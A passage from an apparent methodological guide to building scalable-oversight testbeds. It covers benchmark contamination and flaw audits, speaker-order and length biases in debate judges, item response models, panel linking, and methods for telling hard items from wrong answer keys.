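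BenchMarker automates the search by looking up each question and its correct answer on Google, then having GPT-5 check whether the item appears in the results. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA and 45% of MMLU online, but none of HellaSwag. When the tool flagged an item, human searchers agreed 86% of the time, but it missed many items that people could find. Finding an item online shows only that a model could have memorized it. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items the tool found and 75% on the others, but across all 12 benchmarks the difference was only about two points, and on several the models did worse on the items found online.

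Recall raises the unaided judge's accuracy and so shrinks the measured benefit of help. It can even cancel the whole disadvantage of not seeing the text, as may happen with BoolQ. Khan and colleagues used their unaided judge's score partly as a check for recall, and there is no sign of it in the 48% they measured. That result applies only to the model they tested, so anyone using a newer judge has to repeat the check. The surest fix is to write new items about unpublished texts and keep them offline.

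### Auditing the whole set

BenchMarker also checks for 19 kinds of writing flaw, using a rubric that educators developed for exams. Several of these flaws can give the answer away, such as a key that repeats distinctive words from the question or combines elements that recur across the distractors. Others make an item less clear, such as vague terms. The best model at applying the rubric agreed only moderately with human annotators, so its flags are reasons to review an item, not proof that it is flawed.

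In seven of the 12 benchmarks, more than 90% of items appeared to break at least two rules. Benchmarks taken from student exams had far fewer flaws than those that crowdworkers or models had written. Balepur and colleagues then compared ten models' accuracy on flawed and unflawed items, averaging across benchmarks:

| Flaw | Items with it | Items without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more writing flaws | 75% | 84% |
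| Shortcut | 73% | 77% |
| Found online | 78% | 76% |

Items with a shortcut weren't easier, possibly because BenchMarker excludes items whose question the models could guess, and those may be the easiest ones. Writing flaws seem to lower accuracy because the most common ones make questions unclear, though flawed items may also differ in other ways. An unaided judge in a testbed may therefore score badly because the questions are confusing, and help from a stronger model may or may not fix that. Removing items with two or more writing flaws moved some of the ten models by two places in the ranking. Removing items with a shortcut, or items found online, didn't change the order.

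Repairs can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added distractors written by language models, and the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%, by BenchMarker's estimate. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the marked answer was "zero" and a new distractor was "does not change". When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix TruthfulQA's writing flaws, the share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the items gained a new flaw. A builder should rerun every test after a repair, not just the one that failed.

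Song and Park's audit plots each item by the highest probability a model assigns to any option and by how evenly the remaining probability is spread over the other options. The resulting "probability landscape" describes a benchmark as a whole. ARC's items lie closest together and MMLU's are the most spread out. Song and Park do not use evenness to judge individual items, because the items with evenly spread probabilities differed greatly between models. Evenness is also undefined for two-option items, which have only one remaining option.

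To find individual flawed items, they replaced all the distractors with the names of unrelated cities. This should make the correct answer obvious, and models got at least 98.5% right on every benchmark. Of the 30 items that still caused failures, 21 were false alarms. Most of these asked which option was *not* something, so a city was also a correct answer. The other nine had possible flaws, such as a wrong answer key. Among 373 MMLU items that experts had already checked, the method flagged two of the nine flawed items and no sound ones. It takes little effort and can serve as a first pass, but passing it is only weak evidence that an item is sound.

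### Speaker order

A debate can add cues, such as speaking order, to an item that had none. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments where the experimenters had not tried to bias the judge, the figures were 75% and 32%. The experimenters balanced the speaking order, but if they had always put the correct side first, they would have reported an accuracy of 75% on these judgments instead of about 54%.

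Khan and colleagues dealt with this by having model judges assess each debate twice, once in the original order and once with the two sides swapped. Kenton and colleagues found this unnecessary, because using both orders instead of a random one did not significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance.

The two teams disagree less than it seems, because they compared judging both answer orders with different baselines. When Khan and colleagues used only one order, they always put the correct answer first, as they told Kenton and colleagues privately. Kenton and colleagues randomized the order. A fixed order can badly distort accuracy. Judging both orders or randomizing the order removes the distortion on average, and randomizing needs half as many judgments.

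Random order still leaves some imbalance by chance. With 100 debates and a gap as large as the one between 75% and 32%, the imbalance from flipping a coin for each debate would typically move the average by about two percentage points. Putting the correct side first in exactly half of the debates avoids this with no downside.

Judging both orders also identifies verdicts that depend on the order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the parties and their arguments in legal cases changed many model judges' decisions, beyond what a steady preference for one position could explain. A builder with few questions may find this information worth the extra judging.

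Neither remedy stops a judge from relying on position. Kenton and colleagues found that judges often relied on it more in debates than under other protocols. When the order is balanced, choosing by position is right only half the time, so debate may look less helpful than it would with a judge who ignored the order.

### Argument length and quotation marks

Longer arguments also tend to win. Khan and colleagues found this with a model judge in a tournament where debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words. The judge's preference had made it hard to tell whether a new method of improving arguments worked, because the revised arguments were often longer too. Models told to write 100 words often missed the target, so the team also rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words. Debates judged by people may need length limits too. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue rather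 than debate, both model and human judges preferred longer responses, with a bias of 17.3% for models and 12.9% for people.

A builder can test whether length gives the answer away by always choosing the side that wrote more. With two sides, this rule should be right half the time. If it does better, the honest debater usually writes more, and some of the benefit of debate may come from length.

The marks on verified quotations are harder to classify. A mark from the tool that Khan and colleagues used is evidence that the passage exists, but not that it supports the debater's claim. Judges valued the quotations. Of those who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on them, and model judges did worse when debaters could only argue. But a judge could also just count the marks. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that model judges favored answers labelled human-written over those labelled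 model-written, and answers labelled new over those labelled old, so a label can influence a verdict regardless of the content.

The builder can check how often the side with more verified quotations is right. If always choosing that side is as accurate as the judge, the experiment hasn't shown that judges benefit from the arguments. Marking verified quotations is still legitimate, because a developer could use the same tool in practice and an honest debater may find more supporting passages. But the result would then be about debate with a quotation checker, and might not carry over to tasks where there is nothing to quote.

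Some cues come from the way experimenters produce the arguments. Khan and colleagues had some debaters revise their arguments after receiving a critique, and noticed that those defending the wrong answer were more likely to mention the critique, so they discarded any argument containing the word "critique". They also recommend giving both debaters the same prompt, since different instructions could lead to differences in style that reveal who is lying. To catch unnoticed cues, a builder can train a simple classifier on word counts, numbers of quotations and common phrases, then test whether it picks out the honest side more than half the time in debates about new questions.

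## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from a pilot

Once the items are free of obvious cues, the builder can use the pilot answers to estimate how hard each item is and how well it separates stronger from weaker judges. Two simple statistics are enough for initial estimates. Item response models need more data, but they can compare judges who answered different items, which oversight experiments often require.

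### Two statistics from one table

In the invented pilot below, eight unaided judges answered six items. A 1 means that the judge chose the key.

| Judge | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
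| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportion correct | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | |
| Item-total correlation | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 | −0.49 | |
| Same, leaving the item out of the total | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.71 | |

The item-total correlation works like the key's correlation with score in distractor analysis, except that the total includes the item itself, which inflates the correlation. The inflation would hardly matter with 100 items, but it is large in a test this short. Item 3's correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.38 when its own point is left out of the total.

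Items 3 and 6 have the same proportion correct, but mostly strong judges got item 3 right and mostly weak judges got item 6 right. An expert should look at item 6 before anyone uses it. With eight judges, the other correlations are too uncertain to act on. For example, the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

Both statistics also depend on who took the pilot. If only judges A to D had taken it, item 3 would look easy, with a proportion correct of 0.75. With only judges E to H, the proportion would be 0.25.

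### Three item response models

Item response models deal with this by estimating the judges' abilities and the items' difficulties together. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the judge's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in logits, the unit of log-odds. The log-odds of a correct answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. A judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty has log-odds of zero, which is a 50% chance of being right. The chance rises to 73% for a judge one logit above the difficulty and 88% for a judge two logits above.

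The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability rises from one logit below an item's difficulty to one logit above it, the chance of a correct answer rises from 12% to 88% if the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only from 38% to 62% if a is 0.5.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing level, c, which is the chance that judges answer correctly when the item is far too hard for them:

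P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Setting c to zero reduces this model to the two-parameter model, and also setting a to 1 reduces it to the Rasch model.

Suppose a two-option item has a discrimination of 1.5, a difficulty of 0.5 and a guessing level of 0.5. Its curve passes through these points:

| Judge's ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 51% | 55% | 66% | 75% | 84% | 95% |

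The weakest judges get the item right about half the time by guessing. A judge whose ability equals the item's difficulty of 0.5 has a 75% chance of getting it right, halfway between guessing and certainty. An average judge has a 66% chance, which is only about a third of the way from 50% to 100%.

### What guessing costs

With two options, a judge who picks at random is right half the time, so the guessing level should be near 0.5. It can be higher if a cue remains, and a tempting distractor can make weak judges do worse than chance. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges were right only 41.3% of the time before the debate, which a curve with a floor at 50% cannot fit.

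The guessing level is hard to estimate from the pilot because it takes judges of very low ability, who are rare in practice, as *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) points out. A builder with two-option items can instead fix the level at 0.5 and compare the fit with that of a model without a floor. If weak judges do clearly worse than chance, the model without a floor describes them better.

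Guessing also makes each answer less informative, because a correct answer may only be luck. In the two-parameter model, the Fisher information from one answer is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. A guessing level of c multiplies this by (P − c) / P, where P now includes lucky guesses. For a judge whose ability matches the item's difficulty, a four-option item with a guessing level of 0.25 keeps 60% of the information, and a two-option item keeps 33%. For a weaker judge who gets the two-option item right 60% of the time, it keeps 17%. It therefore takes about three well-matched two-option items to learn as much about a judge as from one item without guessing.

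A two-option item is most informative about a judge who gets it right about 81% of the time. Items this easy for the judges are good for ranking them but leave little room for a protocol to help, so a builder shouldn't choose items by information alone.

Adding up the information from every item shows which ability levels a test measures well. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test that Kenton and colleagues used, had low total information at every ability level because its items were so alike in difficulty and discrimination.

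### Adding the protocol

So far the chance of a correct verdict depends only on the judge and the item. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, allows for more influences. Its usual application is exams in which some examiners are stricter than others. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, a guide from a maker of Rasch software, the influences act independently and add up on a single scale. In an oversight experiment, the extra influence is the protocol:

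log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's ability − item's difficulty + protocol's effect

Suppose debate adds 1 logit to a judge's log-odds of a correct verdict, compared with no help. An average judge, with an ability of 0, faces an item with a difficulty of 0.4. Without help, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance of a correct verdict is 40%. After a debate, they are 0.6 and the chance is 65%. On an easy item with a difficulty of −2, the same effect raises the chance only from 88% to 95%. The gains are 25 and 7 percentage points, though debate added 1 logit in both cases.

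If each item appears under only one protocol, the model cannot separate the protocol's effect from the items' difficulty, and a helpful protocol looks the same as an easy batch of items. The human comparison by Khan and colleagues had this weakness, since its unaided judgments came from a separate batch of questions. To avoid it, a builder can split the items into two sets. Half of the judges answer the first set unaided and the second after a debate, and the other judges do the reverse. Nobody sees an item twice, and every item gets answers under both conditions.

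A single number is sometimes enough to correct for an influence on scores, such as a grader's leniency. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that used five language models to grade answers, found that the graders ranked the tested models almost identically but differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits. One correction per grader removed most of this difference. A protocol's effect may vary more from item to item, because the arguments are different for every item.

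### When help makes some items harder

To allow for this, the builder adds a term for each combination of item and protocol:

log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's ability − item's difficulty + protocol's effect + item-by-protocol effect

The invented example below has 100 items, all equally hard for unaided judges of average ability.

| Items | Unaided | After a debate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
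| 70 items | 50% | 80% | +1.39 |
| 30 items | 50% | 30% | −0.85 |
| All 100 | 50% | 65% | +0.62 |

Debate adds 15 points on average but takes away 20 points on 30 of the items, perhaps because the source text contains misleading passages that the dishonest debater can quote. A developer whose real questions resemble those 30 would be better off without debate, but couldn't tell this from the average.

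Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* describes how to find such items. The builder fits the model without the extra term, then compares the actual answers with the model's predictions. Suppose 40 average judges assess one of the harmed items after a debate. The simpler model predicts that 26 (65%) will be right, but only 12 are. Dividing this shortfall of 14 by the information in the answers, 40 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 9.1, gives an item-by-protocol effect of about −1.5 logits. Adding the average effect of +0.62 gives −0.9, close to the −0.85 in the table.

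Checking 100 items this way at the 95% level will make about five look unusual by chance, even if debate affects them all equally. Estimating how much the effects vary overall is safer than relying on a list of flagged items. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) estimated this variation for a medical question with the same structure in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*. They used a 17-item depression scale to analyze 24 trials in which 5,313 patients had completed six weeks on an antidepressant or a placebo. The drugs helped on average, but the standard deviation of the effects on individual items was nearly as large as the average effect. If the two were equal and the effects followed a bell curve, about 16% of items would have an effect in the wrong direction.

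In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that ignoring this variation can make standard errors as much as 50% too small. A researcher who ignores it in a debate experiment will be too confident that the result would hold for new questions.

Variation between items can also mislead readers about which judges benefit. Suppose debate helps most on easy items. Weak judges have room to improve on those items, while strong judges already get them right, so debate will seem to suit weak judges even if a judge's ability makes no difference to how well debate works. Variation between items might also explain why the cooperative protocol in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* beats debate only with the weakest judge, but checking this would require an item-level analysis.

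### When model judges can stand in for people

Language models are cheap pilot judges but a poor guide to which distractors tempt people. The evidence on difficulty is only somewhat better.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with students on reading, history and economics questions. The researchers correlated the probability each model assigned to the correct answer with the proportion of students who chose it. On the most favorable set, reading questions for intermediate learners of English, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other correlations were weaker, and on some history questions for fourth-graders, the models were more confident when the question was harder for the children. The researchers advise against piloting exams on models that have not been adjusted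 to human answers.

Using several different models does not reliably solve the problem. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models of different families and sizes answered questions from a database course. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated at 0.35 with those from real students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* reports that ten models consistently made the 1,031 items of a Brazilian national exam look easier than they were for people.

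Model answers can also look reliable while missing part of the population. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had a model answer 14 survey items about digital skills as 1,300 invented people, matched demographically to Korean adults. The answers were highly consistent, which test developers often take as a sign of reliability. But the model almost never chose the lowest skill level, which 6,245 real adults had chosen in 14% to 22% of their answers. On the computer items, a developer relying on the model would have added only harder items, although the human answers showed that easier ones were needed too. The survey asked people to rate their own skills, so it is only indirect evidence about judging. Still, a pilot that misses the weakest judges would mislead a testbed builder in the same way.

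In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted two many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, one for human raters and one for 17 small open-weight language models. To estimate how hard each summary was to judge, they measured how far its ratings strayed from the fitted model's predictions. Three human experts and the seven larger language models agreed fairly well on which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.69), but hardly at all on which were hard to judge (0.09). The language models had more trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to the article, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

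In a pilot for human judges, models can still do a first sort, such as discarding items that are trivial even for a weak model. Before relying on models for more than that, the builder should have people answer a sample of the items and check that the difficulty estimates from the models match those from the people.

### How many judges, and which model

In *Sample Size and Item Calibration [or Person Measure] Stability*, Linacre (1994) estimates that, for the Rasch model, 30 people answering 30 items give difficulties accurate to within one logit, with 95% confidence. That margin is wide enough that an item half of the judges seem to get right could have a true proportion correct anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 200 people, the margin shrinks to half a logit at 99% confidence, according to Wright and Tennant (1996) in *Sample Size Again*. They also recommend starting the analysis as soon as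 the first answers arrive, since a large pilot with faulty instructions is less useful than a small one done properly.

These figures assume no guessing. Because a well-matched two-option item yields only a third of the information, a builder would need about 90 judges to get the precision that Linacre expects from 30. Models with more parameters need even more judges. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, cites recommended minimums of 200 and 500 people for the two-parameter model, and *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes that the three-parameter model typically needs larger samples.

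Small pilots estimate judges' ability more reliably than item difficulty. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated the difficulty of exam items using only 30, 50 or 100 candidates. The difficulty estimates were quite unstable, but the candidates' ability estimates never shifted by more than their standard error of 0.3 logits, presumably because the errors in individual items largely canceled out. A builder with 30 judges can therefore trust the average over a set of items more than a list of the best items.

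Picking the items with the highest estimated discrimination is risky because it favors lucky results. If an item happens to separate the strong and weak judges in a small panel perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by splitting their panel of language models in two. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other. On two safety benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

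Researchers disagree about whether the extra parameters are worthwhile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the Rasch model on all eight of their benchmarks because some items discriminated about ten times as sharply as others. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that the two- and three-parameter models predicted answers no better than the Rasch model did, probably because they had too few test-takers. Both findings can be right, because items may differ in discrimination even when there are too few test-takers to measure the differences well enough to improve predictions.

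Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found little use for a guessing parameter, but the models on their panel mostly wrote free answers, which are hard to get right by guessing. Their result isn't a reason to ignore guessing in two-option items.

### Linking an old panel to a new one

An ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so analysts have to set them. They often define the panel's average ability as zero. If a later panel is one logit stronger, an unchanged item's estimated difficulty will be one logit lower. A model judge's ability can also shift while its name stays the same. Truong and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark and estimated abilities ranging from −0.63 to 0.99.

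The remedy is to give both panels some of the same items, called anchors. In this invented example, a builder replaces the judges and reuses four items as anchors.

| Anchor item | Difficulty, old panel | Difficulty, new panel | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 2.6 |

Three anchors each indicate that the new judges are about one logit stronger. Item 4 has become easier by much more than that, perhaps because it appeared in the new models' training data. The builder should drop it as an anchor and add 1.0 to every difficulty from the new panel. A new item's difficulty of −0.3 then becomes 0.7 on the old scale. Keeping item 4 would have raised the shift to 1.4 and made every new item look harder than it was.

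For the two-parameter model, the builder has to stretch the scale as well as shift it. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) filters out unsuitable anchors, gives more weight to those with more answers, and carries the uncertainty of the link into the final difficulties. That uncertainty can be kept small. The standard error of the shift is roughly

1 / √(judges × anchors × p × (1 − p))

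where p is the proportion correct on the anchors. *How Much is Enough?*, a note on linking school tests, considers 1,000 students who get 80% of the anchors right and aims for an error of 0.03 logits, which would take about seven anchors. With 50 judges and ten anchors, the error would be about 0.11 logits, and higher for two-option items because of guessing.

Judges can also link separate sets of items. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the same language models answer every item, so their abilities connect the sets. A builder can do this cheaply by running the old model judges on the new items, if those models are still available.

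Linking works only within the range of abilities that the anchors cover. If the new judges get every anchor right, the builder knows only that they are stronger, and needs harder items to find out by how much. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items near the limit of a model's ability whenever the existing anchors are out of range.

### What researchers have done with these models

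Fonseca Rivera and colleagues carried out the largest application of these methods to AI safety, collecting answers from 192 language models to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, one rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and others test truthfulness. The methods in this section assume that a test measures one ability, but a single ability explained only 47% of the differences between models. Three abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. Models that did well on two of the refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on the one with harmless requests.

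A testbed that mixes reading, mathematics and law could have the same problem. A good law item may have a low item-total correlation just because most of the other items test something else. The builder should calculate the statistics separately for each subject and check whether the same judges do well in each.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also shortened the benchmarks by choosing each question according to the model's earlier answers. On three benchmarks, estimates of the full score from about ten such questions had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so choosing questions this way matters most in small experiments.

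Truong and colleagues tried to avoid the pilot by predicting difficulty from a question's text. They used answers from 172 language models on 22 datasets. A language model turned each question into a list of numbers, and a linear formula predicted difficulty from those numbers. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves. A builder could use such predictions to choose candidates for a pilot, but they only estimate how hard a question is for language models working alone, not how hard it will be for people or after a debate.

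*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaced the usual estimation methods with a neural network that estimates an ability for every model and four properties for every item, including an upper limit on the chance of success. On 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, the network predicted held-out answers correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the best traditional method. Smaller benchmarks built from the items it selected also matched human rankings of models more closely.

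The estimates for individual items are less trustworthy than these results suggest, because they come from only 12 language models. Zhou and colleagues estimated four properties of each item from at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. They showed that the estimates remain similar when they remove some of the items, but a builder would also want to know whether the estimates remain similar with different models.

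When judges give ratings instead of choosing between two answers, the graded response model applies. It gives the probability that a judge awards at least a certain score, such as 4 out of 5, to work of a given quality. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used it to test seven model judges. They made trivial changes to the judges' instructions, using typos, line breaks or synonyms, and treated each version as a separate item. To count as reliable, a judge had to measure quality with about the same precision under every version, and at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates had to reflect real differences between the works.

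No judge met both standards on every criterion. When rating the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o varied by 6% between prompt versions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini varied by 60%. More detailed instructions generally made judges more consistent. A builder can run the same check by giving the unaided judge several wordings of the same prompt.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a reliability statistic as a property of the judge, since it also depends on the works under review, and recommends comparing verdicts with known answers. In its example, a judge checking whether answers contained required elements marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present, but only 0.1% of the present ones as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. An oversight testbed has known answers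 by design, so its builder can report both error rates and look for such clusters.

### When simple statistics are enough

If every judge answers every item under the same conditions, the builder can usually see what to fix from each item's proportion correct and item-total correlation. With fewer than about 30 judges, an item response model will mostly add false precision. Even with more judges, the Rasch model ranks them by total score if they all answered the same items.

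The case for a statistical model is strongest when judges answer different items. Truong and colleagues scored language models on easy and hard subsets of the same benchmark. Average scores changed with the subset, while Rasch abilities stayed close to those from the full benchmark. They also report that Rasch abilities predict a language model's answers to new questions far better than its average score does. This comparison is unfair to the average score, which predicts the same chance of success on every question and so could not have done better than guessing at which ones a language model would get right.

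A builder who has to compare protocols across different items, or replace a judge halfway through a project, should therefore plan for an item response model from the start. Most importantly, the conditions must share some items or judges, because no statistical model can supply that link afterwards.

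## Telling hard questions from wrong answer keys

When capable judges keep missing an item, the item may be hard or its answer key may be wrong. Few answers are marked correct in either case, so a builder who searches for hard items will also collect items with wrong keys.

On a two-option item with a wrong key, the option recorded as the distractor is the true answer. The debater assigned to the key argues for a falsehood, and a judge whom good arguments lead to the truth loses the point. Suppose judges find the truth 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time after a debate, whatever the key says. If a share m of the keys is wrong, then

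measured gain = true gain × (1 − 2m)

If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, the 30-point gain from debate shrinks to 28.2 points, which hardly matters. If 24% are wrong, it shrinks to 15.6 points, and if half are wrong, debate appears to have no effect.

### How selecting for difficulty collects wrong keys

Take a bank of 1,000 items, 30 of which have wrong keys. That 3% is a modest assumption: *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The builder keeps the 100 items that judges missed most often. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the formula for what happens next:

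share of wrong keys among kept items = share in the bank × chance that a wrong-key item is kept / share of the bank kept

If 80% of the wrong-key items end up among the hardest 100, the share is 0.03 × 0.8 / 0.1, or 24%.

| Chance that a wrong-key item is among the hardest 100 | Wrong keys among the 100 |
|---|---|
| 10%, the same as for any other item | 3 |
| 40% | 12 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 100% | 30 |

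Which row applies depends on how much the judges know. Judges who guess between two options match a wrong key as often as a right one, so wrong keys are no more common among the items they miss. But if 90% of judges know the true answer, an item with a wrong key gets a proportion correct of 0.10 and ranks among the hardest. Wrong keys are therefore most likely to be mistaken for hard questions when a builder keeps the items that capable models fail.

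Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, and by the main relabelling 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Keeping only the images that four models failed left 10.8% of the images, and 41.4% of those had wrong labels. By the formula, about 40% of all wrong labels passed this filter, as in the second row of the table. Among the images that all 66 classifiers failed, 61% had wrong labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard questions a builder wants.

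Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known text benchmark, has had similar trouble. Its contributors had to write questions that leading models could not answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which expert review cut to a public set of 2,500. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked that set in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the checked version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Selecting questions that models failed may not be the only cause of these errors, since experts also find it harder to write a correct key for a very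 hard question.

Human review after the selection can remove many of the items with wrong labels. ImageNet-A kept images that a classifier got wrong, then had people pick out the clear ones. Guo found that 10% of the labels in a sample of ImageNet-A were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. QuALITY similarly protected its HARD items by requiring agreement among readers who had unlimited time.

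### Fitting a curve that is allowed to fall

A wrong key leaves a trace in the answers: the better the judge, the less often the judge matches the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for this trace with the four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit, d, to the three-parameter model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is ability, a is discrimination, b is difficulty and c is the guessing level. The new parameter, d, is the chance that an extremely able test-taker matches the key. In human testing, d allows for inattention, as *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023) explains, so it is usually just below 1. But if d is lower than c, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises.

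The method has three steps.

1. **Estimate the models' abilities and fix them.** For this step, Land and Bikel use only items on which success goes along with success on the rest of the same test (a correlation above 0.2). Otherwise, wrong keys would distort the abilities that are supposed to expose them.
2. **Fit each item twice.** One fit forces the upper limit to 1, so the curve can only rise or stay flat. The other forces it to 0, so the curve can only fall or stay flat. The other three parameters are free each time.
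3. **Compare the fits.** The score is the average log-likelihood of the falling fit minus that of the rising fit. Log-likelihood measures how well a curve predicts the actual answers, and values nearer zero are better. A positive score means that a wrong key explains the answers better than difficulty does.

In the invented example below, equal numbers of weak, middling and strong models answered two items. Both have a proportion correct of 0.25.

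| | Weak | Middle | Strong | Fit with limit 1 | Fit with limit 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 48% | 25% | 2% | −0.56 | −0.45 | +0.11 |
| Hard item, right key | 15% | 15% | 45% | −0.51 | −0.56 | −0.05 |

A rising curve fits the item with the wrong key best when it is flat at 25%, and even then it predicts the weak and strong models badly. A falling curve has the same problem with the hard item.

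Land and Bikel tried a simpler method, which estimates the upper limit once and flags the items where it is low. This left little to rank by, because 12,357 of their 19,164 estimates came out above 0.999. The estimate can also settle on a poor solution. For example, one mislabelled item got an upper limit of 0.73, although stronger models matched its key less often.

### What the method found

Land and Bikel ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of them, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, ask which response to a prompt is better. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The score was positive for 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items the method did not flag.

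Land and Bikel compared the method with simpler ones by leaving out items that were a matter of taste and counting the wrong keys among the 200 items each method ranked most suspicious.

| Ranking method | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two fits | 95% |
| How many of the ten strongest models missed the item | 91.5% |
| Low correlation with success on other items | 88% |
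| How many of all the models missed the item | 73.5% |

Selecting for difficulty can select mostly items with wrong keys. The method in the last row ranks items only by how often models missed them, and nearly three quarters of its "hardest" 200 had wrong keys. The method in the second row is a good option for a builder with little time, since counting the misses of the ten best models takes only a spreadsheet.

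Smaller panels also work, up to a point. For the top 100 items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Seven models spread across the whole range include few of the strong ones, which matter most.

Reading the flagged items, Land and Bikel found three recurring sources of error.

- **Mechanical labelling rules.** RM-Bench's makers took a good response and created a worse one by inserting factual errors. For the hard version, they then set a very short form of the good response against a detailed form of the bad one. For a prompt asking for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the supposedly better response restates the task in one sentence and contains no code. The supposedly worse one contains a working program.
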